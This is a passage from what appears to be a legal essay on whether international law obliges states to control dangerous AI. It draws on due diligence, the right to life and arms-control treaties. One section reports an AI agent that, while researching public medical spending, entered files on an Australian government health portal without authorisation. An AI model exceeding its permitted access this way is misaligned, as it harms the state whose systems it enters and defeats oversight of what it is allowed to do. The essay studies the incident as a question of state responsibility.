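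But in paragraph 294 the Court said only that precaution, "where applicable, guides States" in determining what due diligence requires. A government that receives a plausible warning must investigate it and respond proportionately, but it does not have to suspend the activity pending proof of safety. In the Pulp Mills case, the Court had refused to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof under the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, and paragraph 294 does not change that.

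### Where the duty stops

The recent rulings all concern the environment, so a state developing AI could argue that they do not cover software that kills people by disabling hospitals. Other states could rely on the older cases, since the Trail tribunal referred to injury to people and property, and the Corfu Channel case concerned mines, not environmental damage. The Commission's 2001 articles also protect people and property, but only from harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a phrase the Commission used to exclude the effects of economic and monetary policy.

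An engineered virus that crossed a border would meet this condition, and an AI system that made a chemical plant abroad explode probably would too. An AI product that put half of another country's workers out of a job would not. Some people fear the manipulation of foreign voters, or a gradual loss of human control over institutions, more than explosions, but it is doubtful whether the duty covers either.

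The duty also seldom amounts to a ban. The Trail smelter and the Uruguayan mill both kept running. Even for the climate, the Court said that the unlawful act is the breach of a state's obligations concerning greenhouse gas emissions, not the emissions in themselves (paragraph 427 of the 2025 opinion). On this reasoning, developing advanced AI is not unlawful in itself, but a failure to supervise it could be.

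There may be an exception when no lesser measure could reduce a catastrophic risk to a tolerable level. Refusing permission is one of the means available to a state, so due diligence would then seem to require it. This follows fairly naturally from the Court's reasoning, but the Court has never used the duty to forbid a whole technology and would surely want strong evidence before doing so.

### A duty to regulate AI from the right to life

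Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, propose a different basis that is not confined to the environment. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts believe that the development of AI might end in human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the risk is not zero.
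2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore a threat of irreversible harm.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that come from private companies or that no human intends.
4. Read together with precaution, the right to life covers threats that are grave but uncertain.
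5. States must therefore regulate AI in order to reduce the risk of extinction.

The right to life forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily and requires it to protect them. Druzin and colleagues accept that the ban on arbitrary killing does not bind companies directly, so they rely mainly on the duty to protect. They cite the European Court of Human Rights, which has held that this duty applies even to natural disasters, and they reason that it would also apply to an AI system that had escaped human control. They also see a practical advantage, because several international bodies already hear human rights complaints.

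**Is precaution a general principle?** Druzin and colleagues show that precaution appears in treaties on the climate, the sea, biodiversity and chemicals, and in the World Trade Organization's (WTO) rules on food safety. But their footnotes cite several authorities against treating it as a general principle. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that precaution had not yet been authoritatively formulated, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who reads precaution as obliging states to act, thought in 2007 that it applied only to the environment in general international law.

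Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or only justifies action they choose to take. The second reading would help a government defend its restrictions on AI products against a trade complaint, but it would not oblige a government that prefers to do nothing to act. It seems too early to call precaution a general principle that obliges states to regulate any dangerous technology.

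The argument may not need precaution to be a principle of all international law, because human rights bodies have already built some precaution into the right to life. For example, the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. The cases followed a fatal explosion at a Turkish rubbish tip and a flood below a Russian reservoir, but the Court held that the duty to take preventive measures exists before any accident happens. A dangerous AI project differs from these activities, but the analogy is reasonable.

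**Does the right to life protect people abroad?** Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it began on the state's territory or under its control. That opinion concerned the environment, and the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view and refused to hear a complaint by young people in Portugal about the emissions of some thirty other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over the young people under the European Convention.

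The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which most states belong, protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this as excluding people abroad. The International Court of Justice has held that the covenant also applies where a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory, but in the 2025 opinion it declined to say when a state does so (paragraph 402). It is therefore unsettled whether a state has jurisdiction over people abroad merely because something it permits at home could kill them.

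This hardly matters for human extinction, however, because the state developing the technology undoubtedly owes protection to its own population, who would also die. It matters more for smaller disasters. If an AI system endangered mainly foreigners, the argument would depend on the Inter-American Court's broad view.

A non-zero risk, taken literally, is not enough to trigger the duty. Almost any powerful technology carries some conceivable risk of disaster, so this test would not help a government decide what to regulate. Courts and monitoring bodies use stricter tests. The European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" in cases where police fail to protect a particular person. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, uses a less strict test. Its interpretation of the right to life, General Comment No. 36, requires states to act on "reasonably foreseeable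 threats", even if they are not imminent.

Druzin and colleagues cite the committee's decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which it considered threats to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. They do not mention that the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. That finding weakens the case for a breach when a threat is some years away and the government could still respond.

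They could strengthen their argument by claiming more than a non-zero risk. They report that over a third of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey does not show that such a disaster is likely, but warnings from many people who understand the technology, with reasons that others can examine, look much more like the "plausible indications" that a careful state must not disregard.

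Some critics object to the whole approach because they consider AI's benefits certain and its dangers speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration's standard is cost-effectiveness, which means choosing the cheapest measure that works, not fully weighing costs and benefits. They add that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to wait for proof, but it does not fully answer the objection, because AI may also help to cure diseases, and people would die if a rule delayed those cures.

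The duty that survives these tests is fairly general. For dangerous activities, the European Court expects states to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision, but leaves them considerable freedom over the means. Druzin and colleagues do not say what form AI regulation should take. Their argument gives good support for a duty to have a serious system of oversight, but it does not show that a state must stop at any particular level of capability.

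### The Human Rights Committee on developing weapons

In General Comment No. 36, the committee also said that parties to the covenant must refrain from developing, producing, testing, acquiring and using weapons of mass destruction. It derived this duty, which covers development as well as use, from the right to life.

But the committee added that states must do all this "in accordance with their international obligations". A nuclear-armed state can reply that no obligation it has accepted forbids its weapons. Most nuclear-armed states are parties to the covenant and have continued to develop their arsenals. The International Court of Justice had already held in 1996 that the right to life still applies in war, but that the law of armed conflict then determines which killings are arbitrary. The right to life therefore did not produce a separate ban on nuclear weapons.

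The comparison with AI is also loose, because weapons of mass destruction, unlike most AI systems, exist to kill people. The committee's remarks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, apply more closely to AI. It thought that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless they have established that their use would comply with the right to life. This would place the burden of proof on the state developing the weapon.

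One could make the same argument about a civilian AI system that its makers cannot reliably control. That would go considerably beyond what the committee said, and the committee's comment does not bind states.

### The Australian health portal

A recent incident shows how the duty to prevent harm might apply to AI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that in June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had been researching public medical spending. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend, and it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in September and called it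 unacceptable.

OpenAI's conduct is not automatically that of the American government, and nothing suggests that American officials told the agent to enter the portal. Under paragraph 428 of the 2025 opinion, the United States' responsibility to Australia would depend on whether it had regulated the company with due diligence. It would not matter that no human intended the breach, because the duty concerns the care a state takes over risky activities.

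Australia would first have difficulty showing the required kind of harm. Nobody has reported an injury, and reading files does not obviously cause harm through physical consequences. Its lawyers would do better to rely on the Corfu Channel case, which protects the rights of other states more generally. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a similar norm for cyberspace, that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. But the experts called the norm voluntary, and governments still disagree about whether it reflects a binding duty. They also disagree about when unauthorised access to a government's computers violates the state's sovereignty.

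Australia could reply that due diligence concerns the risk as well as the result. An agent that can enter a statistics portal without authorisation might next enter a more sensitive system, with much worse effects. The relevant activity would then be operating such agents with too little restraint, not this one visit. This seems the better view of the incident, although Australia would need evidence of what the agents could do and what restraints OpenAI had in place.

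Jurisdiction is easier to establish, since the United States can regulate a company based there. It would still help to know whether the computers that ran the agent were abroad, because another state might then share the duty.

It is much less clear what the American government knew. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had an internal record of it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, on 10 September, and the agency saw the message the next day. These dates explain Albanese's complaint about the delay, but they only show what the company knew. If Washington first heard of the breach in September, it could not have warned Australia in August. The question would then be whether a careful government would have required the company to report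 such incidents promptly.

A court judging whether the United States had been careful would need to know whether any American authority had required an assessment of risks to foreign systems, and whether anyone had checked the company's safeguards. It would also need to know when the government learned of the breach and whether it then helped Australia investigate. The complaint that Cyprus Mail describes went to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to the American government. Australia was also investigating why its own systems had failed to notice the intrusion, which would matter if it claimed compensation.

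The known facts do not establish that the United States broke international law, and the modest harm would make this a weak first case. But the due diligence standard becomes stricter as knowledge improves, and since September 2026 the American government has had public notice that an agent built by one of its companies can enter a foreign government's systems without anyone intending it. If something similar happens again and causes serious damage, the United States will find it much harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

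## How treaties have limited the development of dangerous technologies

The duty to prevent harm requires a state to be careful, but rarely to stop an activity altogether. Outright bans on developing a class of weapon come from treaties, in which governments agreed on what to give up. A shared danger gave them a reason to negotiate, and the text of the treaty they joined set the limit. Most governments also asked for something in return, such as access to the peaceful uses of the technology, money to replace it, or more time.

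### Biological weapons: a ban defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so states could still stockpile them. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, and Article IV requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, 189 states are parties and another four have signed without ratifying.

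Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers any biological agent or toxin in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The negotiators could not simply list forbidden microbes, because the same organisms cause disease and help scientists make vaccines. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tonne would be hard to justify. The definition has remained useful because it also covers organisms that nobody knew how to engineer in 1972.

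The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, so it does little about accidents. A laboratory that makes a virus more contagious only to study it probably does not breach Article I, even if the virus could escape and kill millions. The article also doesn't mention research, so much early work is lawful even though an attacker could use the results. The convention is therefore an imperfect model for a technology that is dangerous whatever its makers intend.

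The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Parties that suspect a violation can consult each other under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia used Article VI to accuse the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation, so the procedure produced no independent finding on the accusation.

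The worst known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was by the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, which ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining. When anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin later admitted the breach, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a survey of how states leave treaties, cites this as a case of a party confessing. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the treaty.

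From 1995, the parties negotiated a legally binding protocol in Geneva to add a system of checks to the treaty. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, as Whitehair and Brugger reported that year. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that visits to innocent laboratories would put security and commercial secrets at risk without doing much to stop proliferation. His objection had some merit, because a small sample of microbes can quickly grow into a large one, so a visit that finds nothing gives less assurance than it would at a missile factory. But rejecting the protocol left the treaty with no regular inspections.

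The parties were also divided over trade. Article X commits them to share equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. Many developing countries saw this as what they gained from the bargain, and they resented the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly wealthy states that coordinates controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that Iran and some other non-aligned states rejected the continued existence of such arrangements. Mahley replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was "a disarmament, not a trade treaty", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

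Ward (2004) argues that these demands had little to do with the threat of biological weapons. That may be fair about Iran's tactics, but Article X is as much a part of the treaty as the ban. Exporters can also cite the treaty, since Article III forbids parties to help anyone acquire the weapons. The draft protocol may have been less of a threat to export controls than American officials feared. *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (Arms Control Association, 2003) reports that the General Accounting Office, the American government's auditor, concluded that the protocol would not have weakened them.

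A quarter-century later, the parties are still discussing verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes an August 2026 session that made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, while transfer controls remained deeply contested. The working group then had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

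### Chemical weapons: a similar ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It too defines a weapon by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A state may therefore keep chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs. The treaty also lists the most worrying chemicals to guide company reporting and inspections, but an unlisted poison can still be a chemical weapon.

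More than 190 states are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, says each party must send it declarations within 30 days of becoming bound. A party must also destroy its chemical weapons, and destroy or convert the plants that made them. Inspectors watch the destruction and visit civilian factories that handle chemicals listed in the treaty.

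Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory at short notice. The accused state may protect its secrets but may not refuse entry, and the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. This is a large concession from sovereign states, because the judges in the 1927 Lotus case treated the exclusion of foreign officials as the first consequence of sovereignty. But no party has ever demanded such an inspection. Governments may worry about the embarrassment of finding nothing or about inviting a demand in return.

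In 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. This completed the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. The convention's obvious weakness is that inspectors mostly start from what a state declares. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks.

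In return, states received promises of freer trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes and help if anyone attacked them with chemical weapons. They probably gained more from the rule being the same for everyone. A country that had never owned nerve gas could see the countries that had it burn their stocks under international supervision.

### Nuclear weapons: different duties for two classes of state

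Nuclear weapons were harder to deal with because a few states already had them and would not give them up. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation should control everything from uranium mines to power stations. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan (Chesterman, 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*). In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested almost the opposite approach, sharing nuclear materials and expertise widely with states that renounced the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded four years later, was based on that exchange.

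The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets different obligations for states with and without nuclear weapons. Article I prohibits the five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had tested before 1967, from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II prohibits all other parties from making or acquiring them. Article III, as set out in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires the states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, so that inspectors can check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to a weapon. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept these safeguards.

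Article IV gives every party an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. This creates a difficulty similar to the one with microbes, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. A state can therefore lawfully acquire most of the skills it needs to build a bomb before it breaks Article II. Negotiators accepted this risk because many countries would not have joined a treaty that denied them nuclear power.

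The states without weapons also obtained a promise of disarmament negotiations in Article VI, which the International Court of Justice interpreted in 1996 as a duty to reach a result. In Article V, the nuclear-weapon states made a third promise, to share cheaply any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. The idea failed, so the promise brought the other states no benefit.

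North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked to see more, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave. It suspended that notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed it needed only one more day of notice. It tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal as valid, and Finke notes that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

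In this case, the inspectors noticed a problem years before the first test, as the negotiators had hoped they would. But the treaty was then of little help to other states, because the state the inspectors had caught could withdraw from it.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they never promised not to build nuclear weapons. India could not now join as a nuclear-weapon state, because that status is limited to states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 and India first tested one in 1974. To join, it would have to disarm or get the treaty amended, and under Article VIII any nuclear-weapon state that is a party can block an amendment.

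### The Montreal Protocol: limits that tighten over time

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on earth from ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and nobody intended them to cause harm, so the protocol is a closer comparison than the weapons treaties for a civilian technology with dangerous side effects. However, it doesn't restrict research, and companies developed substitutes fairly quickly.

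The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed states to little beyond research and left binding restrictions to later protocols. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required wealthy countries to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. Later decisions turned these cuts into a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

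The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits quickly because they had agreed on an unusual procedure. Once the protocol covers a chemical, they can adjust the schedule for reducing it without a new treaty. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since 1990, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

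This is about as far as states have gone in letting others set their limits on a technology. A party that loses a vote consented to the procedure when it joined, much as UN members consent in advance to Security Council decisions. No state has a veto, as the Council's permanent members do, and a government that cannot accept a decision can leave. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may help produce that consensus, because a lone objector knows that refusing will not stop the others.

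Developing countries with low consumption of the chemicals received ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, arguing that wealthy countries had caused the problem. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to safer chemicals, and both countries then joined. The fund has since spent more than four billion dollars, and developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

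Each party to the Montreal Protocol reports how much of each controlled chemical it produces, imports and exports. A committee examines cases of non-compliance and usually begins with advice and assistance, although the parties can suspend a state's privileges. Scientists can also check the reports by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which all parties should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A technology that leaves no trace outside the building that houses it would be much harder to check this way.

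### Human cloning: agreement on the worst use was not enough

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. A binding ban looked easy to agree on because hardly any government defended the practice, no industry would need compensation, and no country had a lead to protect.

The governments disagreed about research in which scientists hoped to create cloned embryos and take cells from them to treat disease, without producing a baby. The United States, Costa Rica and many largely Catholic countries believed that this destroyed human life, and wanted a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country make its own rules for research.

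Both sides agreed on banning cloned babies, but supporters of a wider ban refused a treaty limited to that because they thought it would implicitly approve of research on cloned embryos. The other side would not give up research that it considered lawful and potentially life-saving. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter.

Governments eventually gave up on a treaty on human cloning, and in March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that considers cloning for research compatible with human dignity can read those words as allowing it. Britain immediately said that the declaration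 was not binding and would not change its policy on research.

The declaration is also weak evidence of customary international law, because many states opposed it or abstained. In 1998 a smaller group of states, the members of the Council of Europe, opened a protocol for signature that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. Unlike the declaration, it binds the states that ratified it.

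The money and extra time that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol would not have helped here, because neither side was mainly worried about cost. Both also treated the line between a dangerous use and the research behind it as a moral question. Governments that want to limit a technology could face the same difficulty if they all fear one outcome but disagree about whether the work leading towards it is valuable in itself.

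### What a treaty can do about states that stay out

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party state without its consent. This rule follows from sovereign equality, since otherwise any two governments could make law for a third.

The next four articles deal with exceptions that are narrower than they look:

- Article 35 allows a treaty to place an obligation on a non-party if the parties intend this and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing.
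- Under Article 36, a treaty can give a non-party a right, and the law presumes that the non-party agrees unless it indicates otherwise.
- Article 37 protects these arrangements from later changes. The parties and the non-party must normally both agree before an obligation changes, and the parties may not revoke a right that they meant to be permanent.
- Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a rule in a treaty also becomes customary law. It can then bind a non-party as custom.

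The last possibility matters most for a dangerous technology, but the non-party can try to prevent it by objecting while the custom forms. There is a good case that a ban on using biological weapons already binds every state through custom. This is harder to show for a treaty's detailed rules. Custom does not subject a state to OPCW inspections, for instance, because inspections need an organisation, a budget and agreed procedures.

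Parties to a treaty can make staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-parties. The Montreal Protocol required parties to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-parties and, later, to stop selling to them. Parties also restricted imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could therefore keep producing the chemicals but would lose most of its export market. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans trade with non-parties in some listed chemicals. American chemical companies did not want to be subject to that ban, so they pressed the Senate to approve the treaty before it took effect in 1997.

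These measures do not breach Article 34, because the parties are regulating their own trade and the non-party has no new duty. The non-party might have a complaint under a separate trade treaty, although such treaties usually have exceptions for protecting health or security. The pressure is much weaker against a state that makes everything it needs at home. It works best when the parties account for most of the market, which is one reason the first few large members matter.

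States outside a treaty sometimes obtain its benefits anyway. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. The treaty's definition of such states includes India, despite its arsenal. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and later agreed to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 they exempted India from that condition. A country that had joined the treaty and given up nuclear weapons could reasonably question what it had gained by doing so.

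### Leaving a treaty

A state can usually withdraw its consent as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council. The biological and chemical weapons conventions have similar clauses. Other states can argue that the explanation is false or that the state gave too little notice, as they did with North Korea, but the clause lets the state itself decide whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy.

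Three months' notice is also rather short. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which even a four-month period ranked only at the 28th percentile. A state that had prepared secretly could announce its withdrawal and have a weapon before the others had agreed on a response. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. No state with nuclear weapons has accepted this clause, so nobody knows whether such a state would comply with it.

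Omitting a withdrawal clause makes a treaty harder to leave, but cautious governments may then refuse to join, and a government determined to break its word will probably do so anyway. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty without such a clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 also allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but on very strict conditions.

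The record suggests that exit clauses do less damage than one might fear. Finke found that nobody has left the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol, and that only North Korea has used the clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, had only two parties, so it ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. But states that stay in a treaty do not always comply with it. The Soviet Union found it more convenient to stay in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheat.

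Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty is freed from its future duties but remains responsible for what it did while it was a party. If it built a secret laboratory in breach of the treaty, for example, withdrawing does not make that lawful in retrospect.

### The equality objection

A limit on further development favors the states that are already ahead, because they keep what they have learned and built while the others lose the chance to catch up. Indian officials described the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides its members into two classes, as "nuclear apartheid."

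Sovereign equality gives states the same legal standing but does not require them to have the same duties, so a state may validly accept less favourable terms than others. That does not make the terms fair or ensure that the disadvantaged state will keep to them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tonnes of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese nationalists treated the ratio as an insult, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty.

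A stronger reply is that states accepted different duties in exchange for something they wanted. The states without nuclear weapons also gained security, because each could be more confident that its neighbours were not building a bomb. Different duties can also favour less developed states, as when the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Whether this answers the objection depends largely on whether the other side kept its promises.

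The wealthy parties to the Montreal Protocol mostly kept their promises to developing countries. They phased out the main chemicals in 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, and they paid into the fund that helped those countries comply. Developing countries had also secured protection in the 1990 amendment, which recognised that their ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. A country that did not receive enough could notify the other parties, who could not use the non-compliance procedure against it while they considered its case.

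The leading possessors of chemical weapons destroyed the stockpiles they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though they did so late. Compliance with Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention is almost impossible to assess, because the parties never agreed on how much sharing counts as "the fullest possible". States that want more access and states that want more control can therefore each accuse the other of breach.

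Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record. Many countries without nuclear weapons have obtained reactors and nuclear medicine, but exporters restrict the technology for enriching uranium. At the treaty's 2026 review conference in New York, Iran and some other states raised the much more serious complaint that the United States and Israel, two nuclear-armed states, had attacked nuclear facilities under safeguards. Many other governments wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. That finding matters because the Article IV right depends on compliance with Article II. The finding does not by itself permit another state to bomb a facility, however, and the attacks are unlikely to persuade other countries that accepting inspectors makes them safer.

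Article VI's promise of disarmament has the weakest record. The world's arsenals have shrunk from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. But the nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 in January 2025, about nine-tenths of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the reductions came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the last of these has expired. A draft at the 2026 conference called directly on the two countries to negotiate a successor, but the negotiators removed that call from the final version.

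The conference failed anyway. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes this largely to a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. It was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The last to succeed was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but its parties can no longer agree on a description of how well they are carrying it out.

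States without nuclear weapons had more leverage before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they could have chosen a fixed period and made the next extension depend on progress with disarmament. Instead, they extended it indefinitely in return for political commitments, which included work towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document of the treaty's review conference over a proposal for a meeting on that zone.

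The Montreal Protocol and Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seem to differ mostly in how states wrote their promises. The ozone fund had a budget, a committee and dates, and developing countries had a way to object if the money did not arrive. Article VI has no deadline and no inspectorate, although states without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards soon after joining the treaty. Governments that are behind in a technology would be wise to ask for a schedule for receiving what they are promised, and to keep something they can withhold until they get it.

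| Agreement | What it forbids | Parties | Checks | Exit | Offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents without a peaceful justification | 189 states | Consultation and complaints to the Security Council; no inspectorate | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful uses |
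| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using toxic chemicals as weapons | More than 190 states | Declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events | The same ban for all, peaceful trade, help if attacked |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for states without them; passing them on, for the five that had them | About 190 states; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | IAEA safeguards, compulsory only for states without the weapons | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament negotiations |
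| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Producing and consuming listed ozone-depleting chemicals beyond a falling limit | All members of the United Nations | Annual reports, a compliance committee and measurements of the air | One year's notice, after four years of obligations | Extra time and money for developing countries |
| Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | Nothing in law; calls for a ban on human cloning incompatible with human dignity | None, as it is not a treaty | None | Not needed | Nothing |

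## What can be done about a state that refuses

A government can stay out of a treaty, leave it, or remain a party and cheat. In any of these cases, only the United Nations Security Council can impose a limit that the government does not accept at the time.

### How the Security Council binds a state

The Council must first determine, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council's members have wide discretion in deciding what counts as one. In 1992 they declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat. In 2014 the Council said the same of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which nobody had started on purpose. A dangerous technology could therefore qualify even if no government planned to attack anyone with it. But the members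 have to make the determination, and a briefing such as the one the Council held on AI in September 2026 does not count as one.

Once the Council has found a threat, Article 41 lets it choose measures that don't involve armed force, such as trade sanctions. If these are or would be inadequate, Article 42 allows military action. Article 25 obliges every member to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other international agreement.

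The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1992, Libya asked the International Court of Justice to protect its right, under a treaty on aviation security, to try them itself. The Security Council then ordered Libya to comply. The court refused to protect the treaty right because, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Council's order appeared to prevail over it.

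A state under such an order consented in advance by joining the United Nations, since members accept under Article 24 of the Charter that the Council acts on their behalf. But governments that joined in 1945 almost certainly did not have computer programs in mind. The Council must also respect the organisation's purposes and principles under the Charter, but lawyers dispute whether any court can review its decisions. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice rules otherwise.

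### Rules for every state: Resolution 1540

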